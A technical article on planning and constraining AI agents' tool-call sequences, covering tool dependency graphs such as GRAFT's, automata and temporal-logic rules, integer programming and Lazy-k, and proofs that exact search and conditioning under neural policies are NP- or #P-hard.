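*GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) plans real sequences of tools. A language model reads a user's request and outputs the whole sequence before any tool runs. In one example, the user asks for a video's audio at a higher pitch, followed by a colourful picture of its spectrum. The correct plan uses four tools, which extract the audio, change the voice, turn the sound into an image and colour the image.

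The permitted orders come from a tool dependency graph. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines one in the usual way, with an edge from one tool to another if the first can output a type of data that the second accepts. For example, an audio extractor can feed a voice changer, but a voice changer can't feed a tool that accepts only images.

GRAFT first gives every tool its own token, so the model chooses a tool by generating a single token. A language model normally builds a tool's name from several fragments of text, and it can produce the name of a tool that doesn't exist. GRAFT initialises the new tokens from the tools' names and descriptions, then trains the model to match descriptions of subtasks to these tokens.

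In the next step, edge reconstruction, the researchers sample paths through the graph and feed them to the model as strings of tool tokens. At each tool, they compare the model's internal state with the tokens of that tool's true successors and of ten times as many wrong candidates. Training raises the scores of the true successors relative to the rest. Some of the wrong candidates are tools that come before the current one in the graph, so the model has to learn the direction of an edge as well as which tools belong together.

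The model then learns to turn requests into plans by imitating correct examples. During training it always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. One wrong tool early in the plan can put the model in a situation that training didn't cover and lead to further errors.

To correct this, GRAFT uses on-policy distillation, which trains the model on plans it writes itself. The model, called the student, writes a plan from the request alone. A frozen copy of it, called the teacher, is also given the list of subtasks and the correct sequence of tools. At every position in the student's plan, including those after a mistake, the teacher gives a probability for each possible next tool, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

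The trained model takes only the user's request as input. Its output is restricted to tool tokens, so it can't name a tool that doesn't exist. But the decoder doesn't check the plan against the graph's edges, so the model can place any tool after any other, and whether the plan is legal depends on what the model has learned.

### Exact plans and legal edges

The table gives GRAFT's results with Mistral-7B, the largest of the three language models tested, and compares them with a beam search through the graph in which the language model scores candidate tools. "Legal steps" is the average share of consecutive pairs in a plan that are edges of the graph.

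| Dataset | Tools in graph | GRAFT: exact plans | GRAFT: legal steps | Beam search: exact plans | Beam search: legal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 23 | 63.2% | 100% | 12.5% | 84% |
| Multimedia | 40 | 74.2% | 99% | 29.1% | 91% |
| UltraTool | 260 | 66.2% | 96% | 15.5% | 72% |
| ToolBench | 612 | 42.6% | 40% | 13.3% | 51% |

GRAFT finds far more of the correct plans on all four datasets, and on the first three it also breaks fewer edges. Gao and colleagues explain that the search constrained by the graph still produces illegal steps because some of its candidates come from the language model's suggestions, which include tools that don't exist.

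However, this comparison is weak evidence of how much the graph helps, because GRAFT had trained on about 2,000 examples from each dataset and the beam search had not. A better test is to train GRAFT without edge reconstruction, which the researchers did on two datasets with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The share of exact plans fell from 62.4% to 60.3% on HuggingFace and from 74.8% to 72.9% on Multimedia. The share of legal steps fell from 99% to 96% on HuggingFace and from 99% to 94% on Multimedia. Teaching the model the graph therefore helps, but most of GRAFT's lead over the beam search has other causes.

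Keeping every step legal is easy if the plan doesn't have to be correct. GNN4Plan, the method introduced in *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (2024), picks each tool only from the successors of the previous one. All its steps were legal on every dataset, but with Mistral-7B it found only 7% to 34% of the correct plans, and most of its plans did not do what the user had asked.

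The ToolBench figures for legality are inconsistent. GRAFT matched the correct plan exactly in 42.6% of cases, and according to the paper, correct plans follow only legal edges. Average legality should therefore be at least 42.6%, even if every other plan had no legal steps, but the paper reports 40%. The results for the other two language models have the same problem. Perhaps some of the correct plans use edges that are missing from the graph, or the two measures treat some plans differently. Until the discrepancy is explained, the legality figure is weak evidence about how well GRAFT handles large graphs.

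On UltraTool, no reference plan has more than five tools, so each has at most four steps from one tool to the next. If GRAFT's own plans are no longer than that, an average of 96% legal steps means that between 4% and 16% of its plans contain at least one illegal step. An error rate in that range may be tolerable for image editing but not for refunds.

A designer could guarantee legal steps by masking every tool token that isn't a successor of the previous tool, since the graph is already available. Gao and colleagues don't report combining GRAFT with masking. Masking would also distort the relative probabilities of the remaining plans, as it does in general. Viterbi's algorithm can't replace masking because GRAFT's choice of each tool depends on all the earlier ones.

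### What a graph leaves out

A graph estimated from data treats every transition absent from that data as illegal. Seminara and colleagues measured how many test plans use only transitions in their graph.

| Dataset | Three-step plans | Six-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| CrossTask | 97.4% | 93.0% |
| COIN | 90.8% | 77.0% |
| NIV | 86.7% | 72.3% |

COIN covers 180 tasks, and NIV has only 150 videos. On NIV, more than a quarter of the correct six-step plans use an edge missing from the graph, so a Viterbi search over the graph cannot return them. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of data. Missing edges aren't yet the main obstacle, since ViterbiPlanNet finds only 18.8% of the correct six-step plans, well below the 72.3% that the graph allows. Its performance also stayed stable when the researchers deleted up to 10–15% of the edges at random.

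For an agent's rules, the opposite error, permitting an illegal sequence, is worse. Suppose the rule is that an authentication must come some time before any refund, and a company builds a graph from records of past customer-service runs. Like any table of neighbouring pairs, the graph can permit SSR, which has no authentication, even if every recorded run was legal. If the records contain a mistake, the graph permits that too, because it is built from what people did rather than from the rule.

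Other ways of building the graph also have problems. *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* lists the work of building the graph by hand among its limitations. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses a language model to add justified edges that are missing, and one criterion is whether a rational user would naturally run the second tool after the first. The added edges make the graph less restrictive, but they may allow tool orders that are natural but forbidden.

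*ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes between hard edges, where the second tool needs a value or state that the first produces, and soft edges, where the order is usual but not required. Language models voted on more than three million pairs of tools from a library of 50,011 and accepted 147,503 edges, of which 71% were soft. A gate that enforced every edge would block many harmless runs.

Edges can also come from experiments. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) describes running a tool with and without its proposed predecessor and comparing the outcomes. The resulting edges connect tools but don't represent their arguments, so authenticating Li and then refunding García would be a legal path. Scoring possible next calls by planning over the graph alone gave worse results than simply ranking them by relevance, because such scores can't distinguish a correct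 call from a call to the same tool with a wrong argument. The scores beat the relevance ranking, by 8.3 points on average, only when they came from a language model that could read the arguments.

A plan can also use only legal edges and still lack a step it needs. Hao and colleagues use the graph to help check finished plans, and they train their checker on correct plans that they have deliberately damaged. In some, they remove a step whose two neighbours still accept each other's data, so every remaining edge is legal but the plan no longer completes the task.

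### Planning before any tool has answered

Both systems fix the whole plan in advance. If the video in GRAFT's example turns out to have no sound when the audio extractor runs, the other three steps are useless, and the model cannot change the plan. Gao and colleagues list the lack of feedback from execution as a limitation.

ViterbiPlanNet's results hint at how much feedback might help. When the model received the first three observed actions of a six-step CrossTask plan as well as the goal, the share of exact plans rose from 10.4% to 18.3%. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because the extra input covers half the plan.

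An agent that can react to results may still choose badly, though. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks in which every tool had a price and the aim was to finish as cheaply as possible. The agents saw the result of each call before choosing the next. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, found the cheapest sequence in fewer than 75% of the hardest tasks when prices stayed the same, and in about 35% when prices changed during the run.

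## Call-once rules, budgets and many rules at once: when exact search grows too large

The rules in the Viterbi examples needed very little memory, but other common rules need far more. A company may want an agent to run every check on a list exactly once, or it may write forty small rules that each look harmless. Even when a call's score depends only on its position, such rules can make it very hard to find the best legal sequence, or even any legal sequence.

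### Every tool exactly once

Suppose an agent must call each of n tools exactly once, and a table lists which tools may directly follow which. Deciding whether a legal sequence exists is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, the check takes one pass through the n calls.

The proof of hardness uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a network of points joined by one-way connections has a path that visits every point exactly once. This problem is NP-complete, as is the closely related problem of finding a round trip, which Richard Karp included in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems.

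Any such network can be turned into a tool-ordering problem. Each point becomes a tool, and tool j may directly follow tool i exactly when a connection leads from point i to point j. The legal sequences are then the network's Hamiltonian paths, since each visits every point once along existing connections. The translation takes about n² steps, one for each pair of points, so a polynomial-time algorithm for ordering the tools would also solve the Hamiltonian path problem in polynomial time.

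This proof doesn't use scores, so accepting a good sequence instead of the best one doesn't make the problem easier. An algorithm that always found a sequence with at least 1% of the best score would still have to find a legal sequence whenever one existed, which is NP-complete. Honorio and Jaakkola (2015), in *Structured Prediction*, say that finding the highest-scoring tree, sequence or other structure is tractable in very few cases, and that most cases are NP-hard and also hard to approximate within a fixed factor.

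A gate can still check each call quickly with the table and a list of the tools already used, but it has no quick way to avoid dead ends. Suppose the tools are A, S, R and N, where N notifies the customer, and the permitted pairs are AS, AR, SR and RN. A run that begins AR has broken no rule, but a search may follow only an authentication, and the agent has used its only one. The legal sequence was ASRN. This is easy to see with four tools, but with many tools, deciding whether a run can be completed is NP-complete even before the first call.

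### Remembering the set of finished calls

Trying every order of 20 tools would mean checking 2.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Dynamic programming checks far fewer. Like Viterbi search, it groups partial sequences that can continue in the same ways and keeps only the best in each group. Here, the sequences in a group have used the same tools and end in the same call. Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published this method in 1962 for finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

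Write U for the set of tools used so far and |U| for their number, which is also the position of the latest call. Then

V(U, j) = score(|U|, j) × max over i of [ V(U without j, i) × allowed(i, j) ],

where i ranges over the other tools in U. The search starts with sets of one tool and works up to the full set, whose highest entry is the score of the best legal sequence. If every entry for the full set is zero, no legal sequence exists.

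This is the Viterbi recursion with a larger state. The automaton for "each tool exactly once" needs a state for every set of tools already used, because runs that have used different sets have different tools left to call. With n tools there are 2ⁿ sets. For each set, the search tries up to n last calls and up to n predecessors for each, so it does about 2ⁿ × n² look-ups.

| Tools | Possible orders | Look-ups | Table entries |
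|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 420 million | 10 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 970 billion | 16 billion |

At a billion look-ups per second, the look-ups take less than half a second for 20 tools, about 16 minutes for 30 and about 20 days for 40. Memory is also a problem, since 30 tools require 16 billion entries of eight bytes each, which fill 129 gigabytes.

### Rules that stay cheap

A budget limits how many times the agent may make some call. To enforce a budget of B calls, a machine needs a counter that runs from 0 to B, which multiplies the number of states by B + 1. The search time grows by the same factor, because each call changes the counter in only one way. If calls have prices, the counter records the money spent. A budget of €100 needs 101 counter values if all prices are in whole euros, but 10,001 if prices include cents.

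When each tool has its own budget, the numbers of possible counter values multiply. Limits of ten calls on each of five tools give 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations, whereas a single limit on the total needs only one counter. A call-once rule is a budget of one, so its counter has two values, and thirty such counters give the 2³⁰ sets of the previous example.

The problem also becomes easy if each tool must be called once but no rule restricts the order. This is the assignment problem: assign n tools to n positions so that the product of their scores is as high as possible. Standard algorithms solve it in about n³ steps, or 27,000 for 30 tools. With the scores from the Viterbi example, the best way to use S, A and R once each is ASR, which scores 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105. A greedy agent starts with S, then chooses R over A, and ends with SRA, which scores 0.036.

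A designer can keep a tool out of a position by setting its score there to zero. But adding a table of permitted pairs turns the task back into the Hamiltonian path problem. Machine learning has a similar boundary. Researchers had efficient methods for training models to predict matchings, such as these assignments, but Vembu (2009) found in *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* that the assumptions behind those methods fail for cycles and partial orders.

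In a partial order, some calls must come before others, and the remaining pairs may come in either order. Its width is the size of the largest group of calls in which no two have a required order. For example, if 30 calls form three chains of ten, with a fixed order within each chain and none between chains, the width is three. The number of calls finished in each chain, from 0 to 10, determines exactly which calls the agent has finished. Only 11³ = 1,331 sets of finished calls are therefore reachable, compared with 2³⁰ if no order were required.

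If a table of permitted pairs also applies, the search has to remember the last call, which is always the latest call made from one of the three chains. That makes 3,630 states besides the start, each with at most three possible next calls, so about 11,000 look-ups cover all 5.6 trillion orders that the chains allow. Wider orders, which have more chains, need more states. Ten chains of three calls have 4¹⁰ reachable sets, or about a million.

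Exact sampling also takes polynomial time under some rules that require arguments to match. The problem is #P-complete in general when chosen pairs of positions must hold the same symbol, but Rivaud and Pachet identify three exceptions: the pairs don't overlap, they nest inside one another like brackets, or one section of the sequence repeats another in the same order. For example, an agent that opens three files and closes them in reverse order, at positions fixed in advance, satisfies a nested rule.

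### Inferring a partial order from recorded runs

Designers may not know which orders a task requires. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) infers a partial order from successful runs of the same task. In one example, an agent sets up a cloud server. It first creates a private network, and can then create a switch and a security group in either order. It must create the security group before authorising traffic, and it can start the server only after creating the switch and authorising traffic. A recorded run lists these five calls in a single order, so it doesn't show that some could have been swapped. Only 8 of the 32 possible sets of finished calls can occur under the true partial order.

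The method looks for orders that explain the recorded runs well. One could measure this by treating all the sequences that a candidate order permits as equally likely, but that would require counting them, which is #P-complete in general. Li and colleagues score each run one call at a time instead. At each step they consider the frontier, which is the set of calls whose prerequisites are complete. They assume that the agent picks call a from the frontier with probability proportional to

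(1 + S(a))^β,

where S(a) is the number of remaining calls that depend on a. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers calls that unlock others. Once the private network exists, two remaining calls depend on the security group and one depends on the switch, so with β = 1 the agent creates the security group next with probability 3/5. A small chance of a random choice allows for errors in the records.

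The method then samples many candidate orders, favouring those that fit the runs. By default, it keeps the requirement "i before j" if it holds in at least a third of the samples. The threshold is low because a missing requirement can make a call run too early and fail, whereas an unnecessary one only stops the agent from making some calls in parallel. For a designer searching for the best sequence, however, an unnecessary requirement may also exclude that sequence.

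On a scientific workflow with 41 steps, the method found 44 of the 48 true dependencies and added 20 unnecessary ones. On a workflow with 22 steps, it took two hours on one processor core. The researchers estimated that a rival method that counts sequences would need more than 1,000 hours.

The recorded runs have to make calls in different orders. If every run creates the switch before the security group, the records don't show whether the reverse order would work. In tests on six cloud tasks, accuracy depended heavily on what share of the call pairs with no required order appeared in both orders. When 80% did, the F1 score, which combines the share of inferred dependencies that are correct with the share of true dependencies found, was 0.41. At 90%, it was 0.87.

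A system that followed the inferred order and used a language model only to handle failures completed all six tasks with about 79,000 tokens. A language model that reasoned about every step completed four and used about 382,000. Without a language model to handle failures, the system that followed the inferred order also completed only four. Six tasks are a small sample, and the token counts don't include recording the runs.

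Like a graph built from past runs, the inferred order can miss a company's own rules. For example, it may miss a rule that customers must be authenticated before a refund if the payment system accepts refunds for unauthenticated customers.

### Many small rules at once

Each rule may need only a small automaton, but the product of several can be huge. Ten rules with four states each can produce 4¹⁰ combined states, or about a million. Often the agent can reach only some of them, as in the refund example, but no general method can shrink the product. Chistikov and Rino (2026) explain in *Intersecting Dense Automata* that for some pairs of automata with n states each, every automaton that enforces both rules needs at least n² states.

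Chistikov and Rino found a way to combine nondeterministic automata, in which one call may lead from a state to several others, with fewer transitions but no fewer states. The usual product pairs every transition of one automaton with the matching transitions of the other. In their construction, one automaton reads the call and changes state first, and then the other does. For two automata with 100 states and 10,000 transitions each, this lowers the maximum from 100 million transitions to 2 million.

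A gate that only checks the next call can run all the automata side by side, without building their product, and refuse the call if any of them refuses it. Forty rules then take forty look-ups. The combinations matter when the gate must check whether the run can still end legally, or when a planner searches for the best sequence.

Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether there is a sequence that every automaton in a list accepts is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains every problem in NP, and most researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

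The proof uses automata to check a record of a computation. In the version in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025), a sequence records every step of a program, including what it reads, what it writes and where. For each memory cell, one small automaton tracks the stored bit and rejects the sequence if the program reads a different one. Other automata check that the steps follow the program. All the automata accept a sequence only if it records a correct run that ends in success, so deciding whether they accept a common sequence also decides whether the program can succeed.

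Small rules can together force a very long run. Suppose an agent has tools numbered 1 to k, each with a switch that is initially off. A call to tool i is legal only if switch i is off and every lower-numbered switch is on. The call turns switch i on and the lower ones off, and the run must end with every switch on. Each switch can be tracked by its own two-state automaton. With three tools, the only legal run is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. With 30 tools, it has 1,073,741,823 calls.

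Real agents stop long before that. If a designer limits runs to a practical number of calls, a computer can check any proposed sequence quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is still NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete, because the Hamiltonian path example needs only one automaton for the permitted pairs and a small one for each tool.

Restricting the kinds of rule doesn't necessarily help either. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010) shows that the problem without a length limit stays PSPACE-hard even if all but one of the automata accept in every state. This covers an agent with many prohibitions and a single goal for the end of the run. According to *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021), the problem also stays PSPACE-complete, even with only two different calls, for locally testable rules, which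 depend only on which short stretches of calls occur and how the run begins and ends.

For a fixed number k of automata with n states each, searching the product takes time roughly proportional to nᵏ. An algorithm that lowered this exponent would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to test whether a logical formula can be true. Wehar also proved a weaker limit, without relying on any conjecture, that no algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to the input length to the power 1.99 when the number of automata may grow.

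### From temporal logic to an automaton

A single rule can also need a huge automaton. Designers often write rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which describes runs that end. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) cites the standard result that every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton, in which each call leads from a state to exactly one next state. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) outlines the conversion, which turns the formula into an "alternating" automaton of similar size, then a nondeterministic one, and finally a deterministic one. Each of the last two steps can increase the size exponentially, so a formula of length n may need about 2^(2ⁿ) states.

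Suppose, for example, that support ticket numbers have n binary digits, and the last call of a run must concern a ticket that the agent opened earlier. A formula can express this rule by comparing the two ticket numbers digit by digit, and its length grows only in proportion to n. But there are 2ⁿ tickets, and a deterministic automaton needs a different state for each possible set of opened tickets. With five digits, there are 32 tickets and about 4.3 billion such sets.

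This growth is unavoidable in the worst case. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) describes a family of formulas for infinite runs with the same doubly exponential growth. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses a different method to build the automaton for a finite-trace formula, but that method is also doubly exponential in the worst case.

A gate can avoid building the whole automaton by storing the current state compactly and computing the next one when a call arrives. In the ticket example, the state takes only 32 bits, one for each ticket.

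A planner looking for the best sequence can use the nondeterministic automaton instead. For the ticket rule, this automaton can guess which opening will matter and store only that ticket number, so it needs just 34 states. It may accept one sequence by several paths, for instance if the agent opens the same ticket twice. These paths all have the same score, so the maximum is still correct, but a total over paths would count the sequence more than once. Rivaud and Pachet proved that counting the sequences of a given length that an automaton accepts is #P-complete if the automaton is nondeterministic, but easy if it is deterministic. So converting a formula can take much more computation for exact conditioning than for finding the best sequence.

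### Integer programming

Integer programming represents a plan with whole-number variables and each rule with linear equations or inequalities, so it doesn't have to combine the rules into one machine. The variable x(t, j) is 1 if the agent calls tool j at step t, and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the sum of the logarithms of the chosen calls' scores.

| Rule | Linear form |
|---|---|
| One call per step | Σⱼ x(t, j) = 1 for every t |
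| Each tool exactly once | Σₜ x(t, j) = 1 for every j |
| At most B calls to tool j | Σₜ x(t, j) ≤ B |
| Tool j may not directly follow tool i | x(t, i) + x(t + 1, j) ≤ 1 for every t |
| Authentication some time before any refund | x(t, R) ≤ x(1, A) + … + x(t − 1, A) for every t |

For 30 tools and 30 steps there are 900 variables, and each new rule adds a few lines instead of multiplying the number of states. Dan Roth and Wen-tau Yih used this approach in 2004 to label names and relationships in text. *Lazy-k* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2023) reports that the added rules improved Roth and Yih's F1 scores by 2–5%.

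Solvers commonly use branch and bound, which first allows fractions, so that a step might be half a search and half an authentication. This easier problem can be solved quickly, and its best score is an upper limit on the score of any legal plan. The solver then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem in two, setting the variable to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. It discards any branch whose upper limit is below the score of a legal plan already found.

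Hemmer and colleagues write that such methods always find the optimum within a reasonable time if one exists. This may be true for the invoices they studied, but it can't be true for every set of rules unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, and the number of branches grows exponentially in the worst case. If a user stops the solver early, it may not have found a legal plan yet. If it has, the user can compare that plan's score with the solver's upper limit on the scores of the remaining plans. For example, if the plan scores 0.08 and the limit is 0.10, the plan has at least 80% of the best possible score.

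### Lazy-k

Some rules can't be written as linear inequalities. Hemmer and colleagues were extracting amounts from receipts and invoices, where the cash paid minus the change should equal the total. Checking this requires software to extract the numbers from the labelled text. Their algorithm, Lazy-k, accepts any rule that a program can test. It generates complete sequences in order of decreasing probability and returns the first one that passes.

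If an agent must call S, A and R once each, Lazy-k first tries SSR (0.21), then SRR (0.126), and then ASR (0.105), which satisfies the rule. Every sequence with a higher score has failed, so ASR is the best legal one.

Lazy-k finds sequences in order of probability without listing them all. It ranks the labels at each position, and the most probable sequence takes the top label at every position. In any other sequence, replacing a lower-ranked label with the one ranked just above it gives a more probable sequence, which Lazy-k has already tried. It can therefore find the next candidate by moving one label down one rank in a sequence it has tried. It keeps these changes in a priority queue, and trying k candidates with n labels each takes time proportional to k(log k + n log n).

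On one receipt, something covers the word "cash", and the amount beside it is three tokens long. The three most probable labellings are malformed because they mix cash labels with total labels. The fourth (4.8% probability) is well formed but labels the amount as a total, so the receipt's figures don't add up. The fifth (4.5%) labels it as cash and passes both checks. An integer programme that enforces only well-formed labels would return the fourth. The researchers therefore let their integer programme continue past failures too, by excluding each solution that failed the arithmetic and solving again.

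The table gives the results of their largest runs. The score is F1 multiplied by the share of pages that satisfy every rule, and the times are averages per page.

| Dataset | Most probable labels | Integer programming, up to 16 solutions | Lazy-k, up to 65,536 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORD | 81.2 | 94.9 (0.7 s) | 93.9 (0.3 s) |
| WildReceipt | 44.5 | 77.6 (5.9 s) | 82.1 (4.2 s) |
| DocILE | 48.2 | 63.6 (16.0 s) | 63.8 (3.0 s) |

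Lazy-k was much faster when a moderate score was enough, matching the integer programme's first solutions in 1/38 to 1/182 of the time. The score rewards legality directly, so part of the improvement over the most probable labels comes from how the score is defined. The researchers also tested only on pages whose correct labels satisfied the rules. With smaller neural networks, integer programming did better, because well-formed sequences were often not among the first 16,384 candidates.

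For call-once rules, the list can become far too long. If all scores were about equal, one in 2,756 sequences of ten calls to ten tools would use each tool once, so Lazy-k would probably find one quickly. For 20 calls to 20 tools, the proportion falls to one in 43 million.

If Lazy-k reaches its limit without finding a legal sequence, it returns "failure" and no sequence. The user then knows that any legal sequence scores no higher than the last candidate, but not whether one exists. Beam search gives less information when it fails, because it may have dropped a legal sequence that scored higher than the ones it kept.

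Lazy-k also requires each call's score to be independent of the other calls. Even a weight on pairs of neighbouring calls would break the ranking, since replacing one call with a higher-scoring one could then lower the score of the whole sequence. Hemmer and colleagues list this as a limitation, because most current language models choose each token based on all the earlier ones, which makes exact search hard even when the rules are simple.

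## The Pachet–Roy proof: why exact search fails for neural policies

Like complicated rules, the policy itself can be an obstacle to exact search. Language models are autoregressive, so the probability of each call may depend on every earlier call. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that finding the most probable complete sequence under such a policy is NP-hard, even when no rule excludes any sequence. Their proof is about symbols in general but is easy to restate in terms of tool calls.

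### A policy that evaluates a formula

The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A computer can check any one setting quickly, but m variables have 2ᵐ settings. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete.

Suppose an agent configures an account that has m flags, and its policy works like this:

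1. In each of the first m calls, it sets the next flag to true or false, with probability 1/2 each.
2. It then evaluates a formula on the flags. If the formula is true, it calls "done" with probability 1, which ends the run.
3. If the formula is false, it writes one of two log entries, X or Y, with probability 1/2 each, and then calls "done".

Each setting of the flags has probability 2⁻ᵐ. A setting that satisfies the formula leads to a single run, which also has probability 2⁻ᵐ. Any other setting leads to two runs, each with probability 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. If the formula can be satisfied, the most probable run therefore contains a setting that satisfies it. If not, all runs are equally probable and all contain a log entry. Anyone who could find the most probable run could decide satisfiability by checking whether call m + 1 is "done".

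For the formula "flag 1 or flag 2", there are five possible runs.

| Flag 1 | Flag 2 | Formula | What follows | Probability of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | done | 1/4 |
| true | false | true | done | 1/4 |
| false | true | true | done | 1/4 |
| false | false | false | X, done or Y, done | 1/8 |

The policy is fast to evaluate, because computing a formula on known flags takes little time. Pachet and Roy also require the policy's description to be compact, meaning its size grows at most polynomially with the problem. Without that condition, the description could be a table of every run and its probability, and searching it would count as fast only because the table is exponentially large.

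As with call-once rules, accepting a good run instead of the best one doesn't make the search easier. The policy could write twenty random log entries after a failed check instead of one. Each run with a failed check would then be about a million times less probable than a run that satisfies the formula, so even a search for a roughly optimal run would have to find a satisfying setting.

### Exact conditioning becomes a counting problem

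Suppose we add the rule that the run must end at call m + 1. An automaton can enforce this with only m + 2 states by counting calls. Runs with log entries are then illegal, and the legal runs with positive probability are exactly those whose flags satisfy the formula. Finding the best legal run is therefore NP-hard too.

Exact conditioning requires the total probability of the legal runs, which is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2ᵐ. In the example, three of the four settings satisfy the formula, so the total is 3/4. Multiplying the total by 2ᵐ gives the number of satisfying settings. Counting them is #P-hard, so computing the total is too.

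A sampler that works from left to right needs similar totals at every step. The run is certain to end on time if flag 1 is true, and has a 1/2 chance of doing so if flag 1 is false. Exact conditioning sets flag 1 to true with probability (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3. Masking leaves that probability at 1/2, because the rule forbids neither value. In a quarter of its runs, masking gets stuck with both flags false, because the rule then permits only "done" and the policy gives "done" a probability of zero.

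*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes rejection sampling, which samples exactly without knowing the total. The method generates complete runs from the unrestricted policy until one is legal. This produces legal runs in the right proportions and takes 4/3 attempts on average in the example, but about 10¹⁵ with 50 flags and only one satisfying setting. No exact sampler can be fast in every case unless satisfiability is easy, because its first sample would reveal a satisfying setting whenever one existed.

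Pachet and Roy extend both results to rules about exact totals, such as the number of syllables in a line of verse. For an agent, such a rule could require a run to cost exactly €20. If every call costs €1, this fixes the run's length at 20 calls. In the flag example, an upper limit of m + 1 calls has the same effect, since all other runs have m + 2. Viterbi search can enforce a budget with little computation, so the difficulty here comes entirely from the policy.

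Rules about how a run begins are easy to enforce exactly. If every run has to open with an authentication call, the agent can make that call and let the policy continue, and the resulting runs will occur in the same proportions as the policy's own runs that start that way. It is hard in general to do the same for rules about how a run ends. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". Computing it directly means adding up the probabilities of all texts with that ending, and their number grows exponentially with the length.

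### Why Viterbi's shortcut fails

The flag policy also shows how Viterbi search can discard the wrong partial sequence when the policy depends on more than the last call and the automaton state. Suppose the formula is "flag 1 and not flag 2", and the run must end at the third call. The partial runs TF (true, false) and FF (false, false) both have probability 1/4, and they have the same length, last call and automaton state, so the Viterbi table keeps only one of them. The policy always finishes at the third call after TF and never does after FF, so if the search keeps FF, it loses the only legal run the policy can produce.

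Adding the flags to the state would prevent this, but m flags need up to 2ᵐ states. Some formulas need fewer. For "flag 1 or flag 2", the state only has to record whether any flag has been true so far. But if there are 60 flags and the last 30 have to repeat the first 30, every setting of the first 30 needs a different continuation, so halfway through the state has to distinguish about a billion settings.

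That formula is easy to satisfy, for instance by setting every flag to true. A huge Viterbi table therefore does not show that a problem is intractable, since another algorithm might solve the problem without building one. The reduction from satisfiability is stronger evidence because it applies to every algorithm.

Pachet and Roy note that the product construction still works for policies with a small state of their own, such as Markov models, but a language model generally has no such state.

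### Policies without exact zeros

The policy in the proof sometimes gives "done" a probability of exactly 1 or 0. A language model can't do this, because it computes probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each token's score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so with two or more tokens, every token has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

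Exact search remains hard even if the policy sometimes calls "done" when the formula is false. Suppose it calls "done" with probability 0.99 when the formula is true and 0.01 when it is false. With "flag 1 or flag 2" and the rule that the run ends at the third call, each satisfying run has probability 0.2475 and the run with two false flags has probability 0.0025. All four runs are possible, so checking whether a legal run has positive probability no longer decides satisfiability. Checking whether a legal run has probability at least 1/8 still does, since the answer is yes exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Pachet and Roy prove that the general question, whether a run of a given length reaches a given threshold, is NP-complete.

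The counting argument also still works. The total is now 0.745 instead of 0.75, but we know the size of the leak and can correct for it: (0.745 − 0.01) / 0.98 = 0.75, which again gives three satisfying settings out of four.

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, had already proved a similar result for an actual neural network with a softmax output. They built a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. The network generates n random bits, then tests them against k linear constraints like those in an integer programme. If d constraints hold, it stops with probability (d + 1)/(k + 2). With three constraints, this probability is 4/5 if all hold and at most 3/5 otherwise, so a threshold between those values identifies the solutions.

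The network could also stop early, which might make a very short string more probable than any solution. Chen and colleagues therefore make the probability of stopping early smaller than about 2⁻ⁿ, which requires softmax scores that grow only in proportion to n. They conclude that finding the most probable string of polynomial length is NP-complete. Without a limit on length, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether any string's probability exceeds a given threshold. Their networks calculate with exact fractions, whereas real ones round their numbers.

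### Finding some legal sequence can be easy

Exact zero probabilities matter if the aim is only to find a legal sequence that the policy could produce. In the original proof, they make this problem as hard as satisfiability. With a softmax output, every legal sequence has positive probability, so whether one exists depends only on the rules, and this can be checked quickly with a small automaton.

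*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit et al., 2025) uses an automaton in this way to guide a beam search. For each state, it computes the distance to a legal ending, measured as the minimum number of tokens needed to get there. In one example, a text has to contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, so the distance at the start is five. Once the text contains "cat", the distance is four. The search drops any continuation whose distance exceeds the number of tokens left. It also raises the scores of tokens that lead towards a legal ending, and raises them further as the token limit approaches.

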